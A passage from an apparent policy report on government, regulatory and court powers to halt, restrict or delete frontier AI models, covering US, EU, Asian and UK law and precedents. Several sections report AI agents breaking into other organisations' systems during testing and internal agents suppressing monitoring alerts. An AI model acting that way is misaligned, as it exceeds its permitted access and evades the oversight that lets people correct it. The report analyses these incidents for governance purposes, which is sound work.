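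The bill's own penalties are also less severe than those under export law, and they don't include prison. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or about $600 million a month. That would ruin a company earning $500 million a year, but it is much less than the roughly $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX at the full price of their enlarged contract. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce an order, which would probably matter more to a big developer than the fine but would take longer.

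Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports objections from TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea in principle. Marlin thinks the bottleneck is detection, since nobody can shut down what they haven't noticed. Marlin also warns that a false alarm could shut down something critical, and that attackers could try to steal the switch or fake an order to use it. Marlin's complaint that nobody has defined who decides is a little unfair, because the bill names the Secretary. The other objections apply to any off switch that works quickly.

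By October 5 the bill had 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded vote, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *HR9917*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions two related bills, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER AI Act from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte.

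### California and New York

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials whether the state should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He had vetoed a bill in 2024 that contained the same idea (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

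The answer came on November 18 and went beyond the question. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends requiring companies to develop independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and letting the state order "an immediate shutdown in an emergency". Such an order would take effect before any court had reviewed it, as the June order did. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

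That condition makes the proposal narrower than it sounds. A company that was working on a fix, as Anthropic said in June it was willing to do, could argue that it had not refused anything. But the condition also gives a developer a strong incentive to act first.

The governor's office lists emergency shutdown authority as a new power, and current state law has no equivalent. California's *SB 53*, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states can fine a company that breaks these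 rules. Neither law includes a procedure for ordering a developer to shut down a running model, so an official who received an alarming report would have to ask the developer to act or contact the federal government.

California's proposal needs legislation, and Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign it. A state order would also raise questions that a federal one doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so California could certainly fine them, but they might offer to switch a model off only for Californians. The Trump administration could also go to court. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

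### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The government has a more developed power to stop a product in aviation. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model within five months. The two crashes killed 346 people. Three days after the second, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order that barred US airlines from flying the plane and everyone else from flying it in US airspace. By law, the FAA can issue such an order without notice when it finds that air safety requires immediate action.

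The FAA worked out what Boeing had to do to get the plane back into service during the grounding, not in the order. In August 2020 it published a proposed list of repairs and asked for comments. In November 2020, 20 months after grounding the plane, it issued the final version and lifted the order. Each plane needed new flight-control software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight before it could carry passengers, and pilots needed new training.

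The FAA can also do this quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 similar planes. It approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, which is also how long the controls on Fable 5 lasted. Airlines could return each plane to service once it had passed inspection.

| | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | 737 MAX grounding, 2019 |
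|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Commerce decides that the company needs a licence | A covered incident has occurred | The FAA finds an air safety emergency |
| Who orders it | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security | FAA |
| What officials must disclose, or did disclose | Nothing technical | A report to Congress | The proposed repairs and the reasons for them |
| How the product comes back | Private negotiation | The draft sets no test or deadline | Published repairs, plane by plane |

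The last row shows the most important difference. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, complains that Fable 5 came back through private letters, without any published standard for what had caused the order or what had satisfied the government. Another developer that receives such a letter won't know what to fix. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve the process for ordering a shutdown but leave the process for lifting one much as it was.

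Rasser, who works at a Washington think tank, proposes a fuller replacement. A new agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a model. It could then impose a temporary order, but it would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger, from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat.

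Rasser argues that such a ladder would have given the government options in June between doing nothing and switching the models off worldwide. This is partly right, but Commerce found an intermediate option under existing law two weeks later, when it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Maldonado treats that as proof that a narrower order had been possible from the start. On June 12, officials mainly lacked a procedure that made them consider one.

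The lapse rule protects developers from an agency that forgets about them, but it could also let a dangerous model return to the market because paperwork was late. Letting a developer go to court when a deadline passes would be safer.

Models are harder to clear for return to service than planes. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before it flew, so the repaired plane already had a standard to meet. Inspectors could also check each plane for the same list of repairs, but nobody can inspect a model and confirm that it has no jailbreaks left. Anthropic's new classifier blocked one technique more than 99% of the time, and an agency would have to decide whether that was enough and how hard testers should try to find other jailbreaks. It could set a rule in advance, for example that a team of skilled attackers must fail for a certain number of hours, but any such number would be somewhat arbitrary.

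The FAA's long experience didn't keep politics out of the decision either. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and Trump announced the American grounding himself. The FAA had also let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Rasser wants fixed terms for the new agency's leaders and government funding instead of industry fees, to make it harder for companies or the White House to control it.

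The agency would also need far more people. Rasser suggests building it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's team for testing models. The center has roughly 30 employees, compared with more than 40,000 at the FAA.

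## What regulators outside the United States can order

The European Union already has much of what the American proposals would create. Its AI Act authorizes the European Commission, the EU's executive, to have a general-purpose AI model taken off the market. The Act also sets out a procedure and lets a court review any fines. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

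One argument for giving this power to a regulator is that developers and cloud companies have money at stake, and that the US Commerce Department published no technical reasons for its June order. A regulator earns nothing from the model and has to follow rules that lawmakers wrote before the dispute began. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, argues in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that the formal power belongs with a public body that has technical capacity, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

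The EU's power is also stronger in practice than it was a year ago. The Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. IAPP writes that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the model during that period, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Since August, companies have risked a fine just for blocking an evaluation.

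### The European procedure, step by step

If the Commission suspected that criminals were using a model on sale in Europe to break into hospitals, the AI Office would probably start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue". The office has called this its preferred first tool, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. If the dialogue didn't settle the matter, the office could formally demand documents under Article 91.

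The next step is an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to matter to the whole EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, lets testers ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers looked at.

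The AI Office may then choose to open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them. Many AI cases may well end this way too. Fable 5 came back through a similar private agreement.

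If talks with the developer fail, the Commission can ask it under Article 93 to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because customers have no copy to return.

*Article 93*, as published on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but to request a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text sets the loosest condition for withdrawal, the harshest measure, though a court would probably expect strong evidence that a withdrawal was necessary.

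An Article 93 request is in effect an order, because a developer can be fined for not complying. Under *Article 101*, also on the European Commission's website, a developer that fails to comply, intentionally or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. By contrast, Anthropic spent hours on June 12 declining an American request without legal penalty. But an Article 93 request is backed only by a fine, whereas violating American export law can also lead to prison.

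A fine might not be enough to make a developer withdraw a very profitable model. A developer that makes a fifth of its revenue from European users of its main model could lose more by withdrawing it for a year than by paying the maximum fine once. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept the model available, and few companies would want to defy a regulator openly in so large a market. Still, the developer could choose to pay the fine and keep the model available, a choice that Anthropic's board didn't really have in June.

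### How long it might take

The Act sets no overall timetable. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the main duties taking effect, and issued its first fine two years later, in December 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it 14 months later, so a fine that took as long as the one against X would have come after the model was retired.

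Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, identifies a related problem in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A developer can tell the regulator that it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. The switch might fix the problem, but the new model might have the same flaw, and the AI Office would then have to redo much of its work.

The X case took two years, which shows how slowly the Commission punishes companies, but the Commission can request a model's withdrawal before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can act faster still under the July regulation, which lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a prima facie finding, one that looks right at first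 sight, that the developer has broken the Act.

The Commission's power to order interim measures is, on paper, the EU's nearest equivalent to the June letter. The Commission can use it only when a developer appears to have broken the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule. The power also appears in a procedural regulation, while the Act called only for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers never granted. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach.

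The AI Office also needs enough staff to notice an emergency. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Both the safety unit's and the enforcing unit's reported headcounts are slightly larger than the American testing centre's entire staff. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

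### European customers, but not the running model

An Article 93 request concerns the model's availability on the EU market. Under this report's definitions, withdrawal from that market is an access restriction, because the developer could comply by cutting off customers in the EU and serving everyone else. Sorting users by location would be much easier than sorting them by nationality, since billing and IP addresses give a fair idea of where customers are. The model could probably keep running in a data centre in Ireland, as long as it served only users outside the EU.

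Blocking a model within a regulator's jurisdiction adequately protects people there if the model harms its users, for example by giving them bad medical advice. It does little to prevent attacks from abroad. A criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, while the hospital's security staff would have lost access to it.

The Act's "stop button" is meant for the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring. Providers will have to let them halt the system safely. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button. Lawmakers have postponed the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

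### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test concerns models that broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were evaluating them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The Commission was talking to both companies by July 31, as Reuters reported in Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

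Its first formal step was broader, with information requests sent to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by August 26 (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent its own requests.

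The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In November, civil society organisations and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with every available step, up to removing models from the market.

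On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still on the first step with both OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public sign that it wants either company to withdraw a model.

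The AI Office may not have the right to punish the companies for these incidents. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which Apollo Research quotes, excludes "research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. The companies' best argument is that they were doing exactly this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

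The Commission holds that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, the offence would be the poor risk assessment that let the agents out, not the test itself. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, takes an intermediate position. It thinks the exclusion ends when a company first deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it, but is somewhat unsure how this applies to general-purpose models.

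The wording favours the companies if the models had never been released or put into service. It helps them much less if any of the models was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. Either way, the exclusion shouldn't stop the Commission from using what happens in a test as evidence about a model on sale in Europe.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Few other laws go as far as the EU's. Perez's survey of forty instruments covered laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. It left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban a particular output. Provisions counted if they let an authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or made developers build in the ability to stop, but suspending a single user didn't count.

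Seven instruments met this test: the EU AI Act, two each from China and South Korea, one from Vietnam, and a California law under which a company that disables the labels on an AI system's output can lose its licence to use the system. Most of the others either require reports, labels or assessments, or have no legal force.

Stopping powers are less rare than the total of forty suggests, because thirteen of the instruments are US state laws about companion chatbots and distressed users. If those thirteen were counted as one, seven of 28 instruments would include a stopping power. Perez's more important finding is that only one binding provision in the collection, Article 93, applies to a general-purpose model. The others apply to the systems and services that companies build on such models.

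In South Korea, a law on digital services lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one that it never built. Perez doubts that a power held by so many agencies would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

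Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete national scheme in the survey. But Vietnam has limited leverage, because an American developer could comply by leaving a fairly small market and keep running the model elsewhere.

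China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Regulators can order a generative AI service suspended if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chatbots must limit or stop the service themselves if they discover a major security threat. For services based abroad, the rules provide for technical measures, in practice blocking. The Chinese government probably has more practical authority over its own developers than these rules give it, though not over the open-weight models they have already released.

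### What happened when countries blocked a chatbot

National regulators have taken popular AI services offline several times, mostly using laws that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator whose order led a company to block a frontier model across a country. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users, even though the order didn't tell it to switch ChatGPT off.

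People immediately began getting around Italy's block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose.

| Service and country | What the authority restricted | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
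| ChatGPT, Italy | Processing of Italians' data | Four weeks, 2023 | OpenAI added privacy notices, an opt-out from training and an age confirmation |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads of the app | Ten weeks, 2025 | DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
| Grok, Malaysia | Access to the chatbot | Under two weeks, 2026 | X added safeguards against sexualised images |
| Grok, Indonesia | Access to the chatbot | Three weeks, 2026 | X gave written commitments |

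None of these regulators seems to have backed down under public or commercial pressure. Within days of the ChatGPT block, Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called it disproportionate, but the authority kept it in place until OpenAI had made changes. Commercial pressure mainly affected the companies, which wanted their users back.

However, a regulator that has cut off a popular service has good reason to accept a reasonable offer quickly, and this pressure may have weakened the conditions for restoring access. The Italian authority let ChatGPT return with a simple age confirmation and a promise of proper age checks later, without settling whether OpenAI's training had been lawful. Indonesia restored Grok based on commitments that X had not yet proved it would keep.

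Regulators have less influence over a company that cares less about the market. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block anyway and does not appear to have lifted it. Later that year, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores or comply with the law. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google.

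These cases are good evidence that a regulator can remove a hosted service from one country within days and keep it out until the company offers concessions. They are weaker evidence of what a regulator could do about a model's dangerous abilities, because the complaints concerned privacy and sexualised images, which an official can establish without testing how well a model can hack, and because the company kept serving the rest of the world in each case.

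### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best-known teams for testing frontier models, tests them by agreement with the developers and can't order anyone to withdraw a model. According to Perez, Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

The Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for social networks and search engines, is the closest Britain has to a power to shut down a deployed model. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a service that breaks the Act and, in serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block it. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the images Grok was producing. These powers depend on illegal or harmful content, so they would be poorly suited to a model whose main danger was its ability to break into computers.

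In a statement from his office on November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated such principles should come first.

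The argument for this order is reasonable. Britain hosts few of the companies involved, and a shutdown only in Britain would leave a model running everywhere else. But nearly every government and developer already says that humans must stay in control, so agreeing on that is the easy part. The compact would also have to settle which humans can order a shutdown, and whether an American company would have to obey a British shutdown order.

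## The view that courts have the last word

Nearly every order described so far can end up before a judge. A developer can ask an American court to cancel a Commerce Department letter, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a Commission fine, and a cloud company that cuts off a customer can expect a lawsuit like the one Parler brought against AWS. If judges settle all these disputes, they have a good claim to the final say over whether a model runs.

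Courts can also start a shutdown when someone asks them to. A judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and can fine or jail people who disobey. In federal courts, an injunction binds the company, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps the company break it. A cloud provider that kept serving a model after receiving a copy of the order would seriously risk these penalties.

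Colgan and colleagues doubt that officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity in time. They conclude that if private firms don't act voluntarily, "the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts", which could, for instance, order an unwilling data centre operator to act. This conclusion depends partly on how bad they judge the alternatives to be, and it assumes that somebody has found the data centre.

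Many judges can also make an unpopular decision and keep their jobs. Federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, and Congress can't cut their pay. State judges have less protection. California's trial judges serve six-year terms and can face challengers, although few do. In 1986, California's voters removed three justices of the state supreme court. In Delaware, whose corporate law governs Anthropic and OpenAI, the governor appoints judges for 12-year terms.

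### What a claimant has to show

A lawsuit can take years. Anyone who wants a model off sooner has to ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, set out the test that federal courts use. The claimant must show that:

- it will probably win the case;
- without the order, it will probably suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair;
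- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the claimant;
- the order would be in the public interest.

In that case, environmental groups wanted the US Navy to limit its use of sonar in training off California, because the noise might injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had found that serious harm was almost certain. The groups still lost, because the Supreme Court thought the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines plainly outweighed the harm to the animals.

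The Court also held that a mere possibility of harm isn't enough. This is a problem for the most serious warnings about frontier models, which often concern unlikely but enormous disasters. Expert testimony that a model had a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic would describe a terrible risk, but it wouldn't show that harm was likely.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, would have let a very strong legal case make up for a lower likelihood of harm. Lynch argues in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* that only a minority of courts have abandoned this kind of sliding scale. The federal appeals court that covers California will accept a weaker legal case if the balance of hardship is lopsided, but still requires the irreparable harm to be likely.

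A claimant also needs standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court, this requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. A hospital might qualify if criminals broke into it with a model's help, but a citizen who fears that AI will go badly wrong would not. State attorneys general have an easier time in state court, because state law lets them sue on the public's behalf without being injured themselves.

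A temporary restraining order is faster than a preliminary injunction. A judge can issue one the day someone asks and, in an extreme case, without hearing from the other side. In federal court an order issued that way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia used one to disable 277 internet domains behind Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, before its operators knew about the case. The hacking agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine would be a good target for a similar order. But Perez points out that a fast court doesn't shorten the time investigators need to detect a threat and work out where to interrupt it.

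The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. A federal injunction stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it, which an appeals court can do within hours. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a party to take action, but not one that only forbids something.

### An attorney general against a popular model

Suppose California's attorney general has evidence that criminals are using a popular model to break into hospital computer systems, and the developer insists that its filters are good enough. On Monday morning the state's lawyers tell the company that they will be in San Francisco Superior Court on Tuesday. There they ask for a temporary restraining order and submit sworn statements from a hospital and two security experts.

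The judge could order the model shut down that day, and would then have to hold a fuller hearing within about three weeks. At that hearing the state would face an easier test than the federal one. California judges consider how likely the claimant is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. If the state is suing under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company.

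The company can rebut that presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. It would describe its lost income and the customers, probably including some hospitals, whose products had stopped working, and it would argue that the First Amendment protects the model's answers as speech. It would also offer to install a better filter within days. Most judges would probably accept the filter, because a trial judge has no technical staff and ordering a fix that might not work looks less drastic than switching off a service that millions of people use.

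If the judge ordered a withdrawal anyway, the company would appeal and argue that the order forces it to dismantle a running service. The state would reply that the order only forbids the company from offering a dangerous product. If the company won that argument, its appeal would automatically suspend the order, and the company could turn the model back on.

In a similar case, California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating their drivers as independent contractors. On August 10 a judge ordered the companies to stop doing so, but delayed the order for ten days. Both said they would have to suspend rides across the state. On August 20, hours before the planned suspension, an appeals court put the order on hold. It upheld the order in October, but rides continued without interruption, and in November voters passed Proposition 22, a measure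 funded largely by the companies, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

A judge would surely act faster in a case about attacks on hospitals than in one about employment status. But a popular company can ask for a delay at each stage, and in California it can also try to change the law through a ballot measure.

### The suits against OpenAI

California's lawsuit seems to ask for less than a shutdown. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards they need. He calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. States have also brought public nuisance claims against polluters and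 opioid companies.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Press reports of the suit mention no request to take a model offline. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, including its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

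The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so a final judgment is probably a long way off. Florida sued OpenAI earlier. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding the risks of ChatGPT while marketing it to the public, including children.

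An order to change practices could still lead to a shutdown later. If a judge required OpenAI to keep certain safeguards and the company did not, Bonta could go back to the same judge instead of starting a new case. The judge could then hold the company in contempt and impose fines or stricter conditions.

Apple's dispute with the games company Epic suggests how a developer might respond to a court order. A court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. According to Perez, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen to deter users. The judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be held in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text doesn't mention the conduct. If the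 answer is no, a developer ordered to withdraw one named model might be able to release a closely related model under another name. Claimants would then need to describe the forbidden abilities as well as the model.

No court appears to have ordered a developer to withdraw a frontier model. The nearest example may be a November 2025 judgment from Munich, which was open to appeal. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and ordered the company to stop reproducing them. In this report's terms, that order is a very small access restriction.

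### The drilling moratorium and the Fable order

A court can also stop a shutdown, but the government may be able to order it again. Both happened after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, which owned ships that served the rigs, sued on June 7 along with about 40 other companies. On June 22 a federal judge blocked the suspension, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

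Judge Southwick (2013) describes the government's response in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the same day that a new order was coming. The department told the operators of the 33 affected wells that the old order had no legal effect for now, and asked an appeals court to suspend the injunction. The court refused, but said the government could come back if drilling was about to restart. On July 12 the department replaced the moratorium with one that was the same "in scope and substance" but had more evidence and a fuller explanation. It lifted the second moratorium on October 12, a few weeks early.

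The companies had won in court but gained very little. An industry lawyer attended a meeting with officials during those three weeks and took the officials' comments as a signal not to spend money on restarting, because a second moratorium would soon halt the work again.

The trial judge later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2013 because the injunction had blocked the May moratorium but did not prohibit a new one. Southwick quoted the Supreme Court's warning that judges should use such powers with restraint because they are "shielded from direct democratic controls". Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), written about an earlier version of the decision, notes that one judge dissented, arguing that the department had in practice kept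 the first moratorium in place.

A developer that won an injunction against a Commerce Department letter could face the same problem, because Commerce could write a more legally defensible one. The developer would have one advantage over the drillers, because restarting a rig is slow and expensive, while Anthropic could switch a model back on the same day and earn money from it until the next letter arrived.

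The only known legal challenge to the June order so far came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. According to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada lost access to the models. On June 23, Legion asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction. Anthropic was not a party, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026).

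Legion plausibly has standing. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint as asserting a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and losing access to a product is a concrete injury. Rasser reports that Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

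Legion would have found it harder to win than the drillers did. The drillers relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts cancel a decision that an agency hasn't properly explained. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of that law, including its rules on judicial review. Legion therefore has to argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order at all, not just that it explained the order poorly. An injunction might also have helped only Legion, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges generally can't grant injunctions broader than the claimants need. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to serve Legion's Canadian staff but no other customer's.

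Timing was also against Legion. The drillers got their injunction 15 days after suing, which is quick for a complicated case. At the same pace, Legion would have had one on July 8, eight days after Commerce withdrew the controls. Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon began on March 9, and by late April the government was appealing an injunction, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Reaching that stage took longer than the whole Fable episode.

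The return of Fable 5 removed Legion's immediate problem but did not automatically end its case. Courts usually dismiss a lawsuit as moot once there is nothing left for them to fix. They can make an exception when the defendant stopped voluntarily and could start again, and Lutnick reportedly kept the right to reimpose the controls. The trial judge in the drilling case used this exception to let that case continue after the first moratorium ended. No ruling in Legion's case appears to have been reported, so its status is unclear. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the government will have kept two frontier models from the public for more than two weeks without any judge deciding whether it was allowed to.

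### Orders to destroy a model

American authorities have already made companies delete AI models, though not frontier ones. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have let the company keep the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly from that data.

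The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2024 over a facial-recognition system in its shops. It had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and it could not use facial recognition in its shops for five years. Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested the order.

A frontier developer probably would fight such an order, and the same wording would be much harder to apply to it. Developers often use one model's answers to help train the next, so an order covering every model derived "in whole or in part" from a forbidden one might apply to most of a company's current products. A narrower order would leave the company with models that retained much of the deleted model's knowledge.

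Checking that the company had obeyed would also be difficult. Everalbum and Rite Aid only had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. Copies can be hidden, and Perez notes that further training can make a derivative of the deleted model hard to recognise. An agency that supervises a company for years might learn how to check, but a judge who issues one order and moves on to other cases probably won't. The Rite Aid order's ban on use is easier to enforce, since a shop's customers and staff can see cameras. Customers would likewise notice if a banned model started answering questions again.

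A lawsuit can also prevent deletion. Once a company expects to be sued, it has to keep evidence that might be relevant, and a court can punish it for destroying that evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order them to destroy models trained on its articles. In May 2025 a judge in that litigation ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI had to save new logs until late September.

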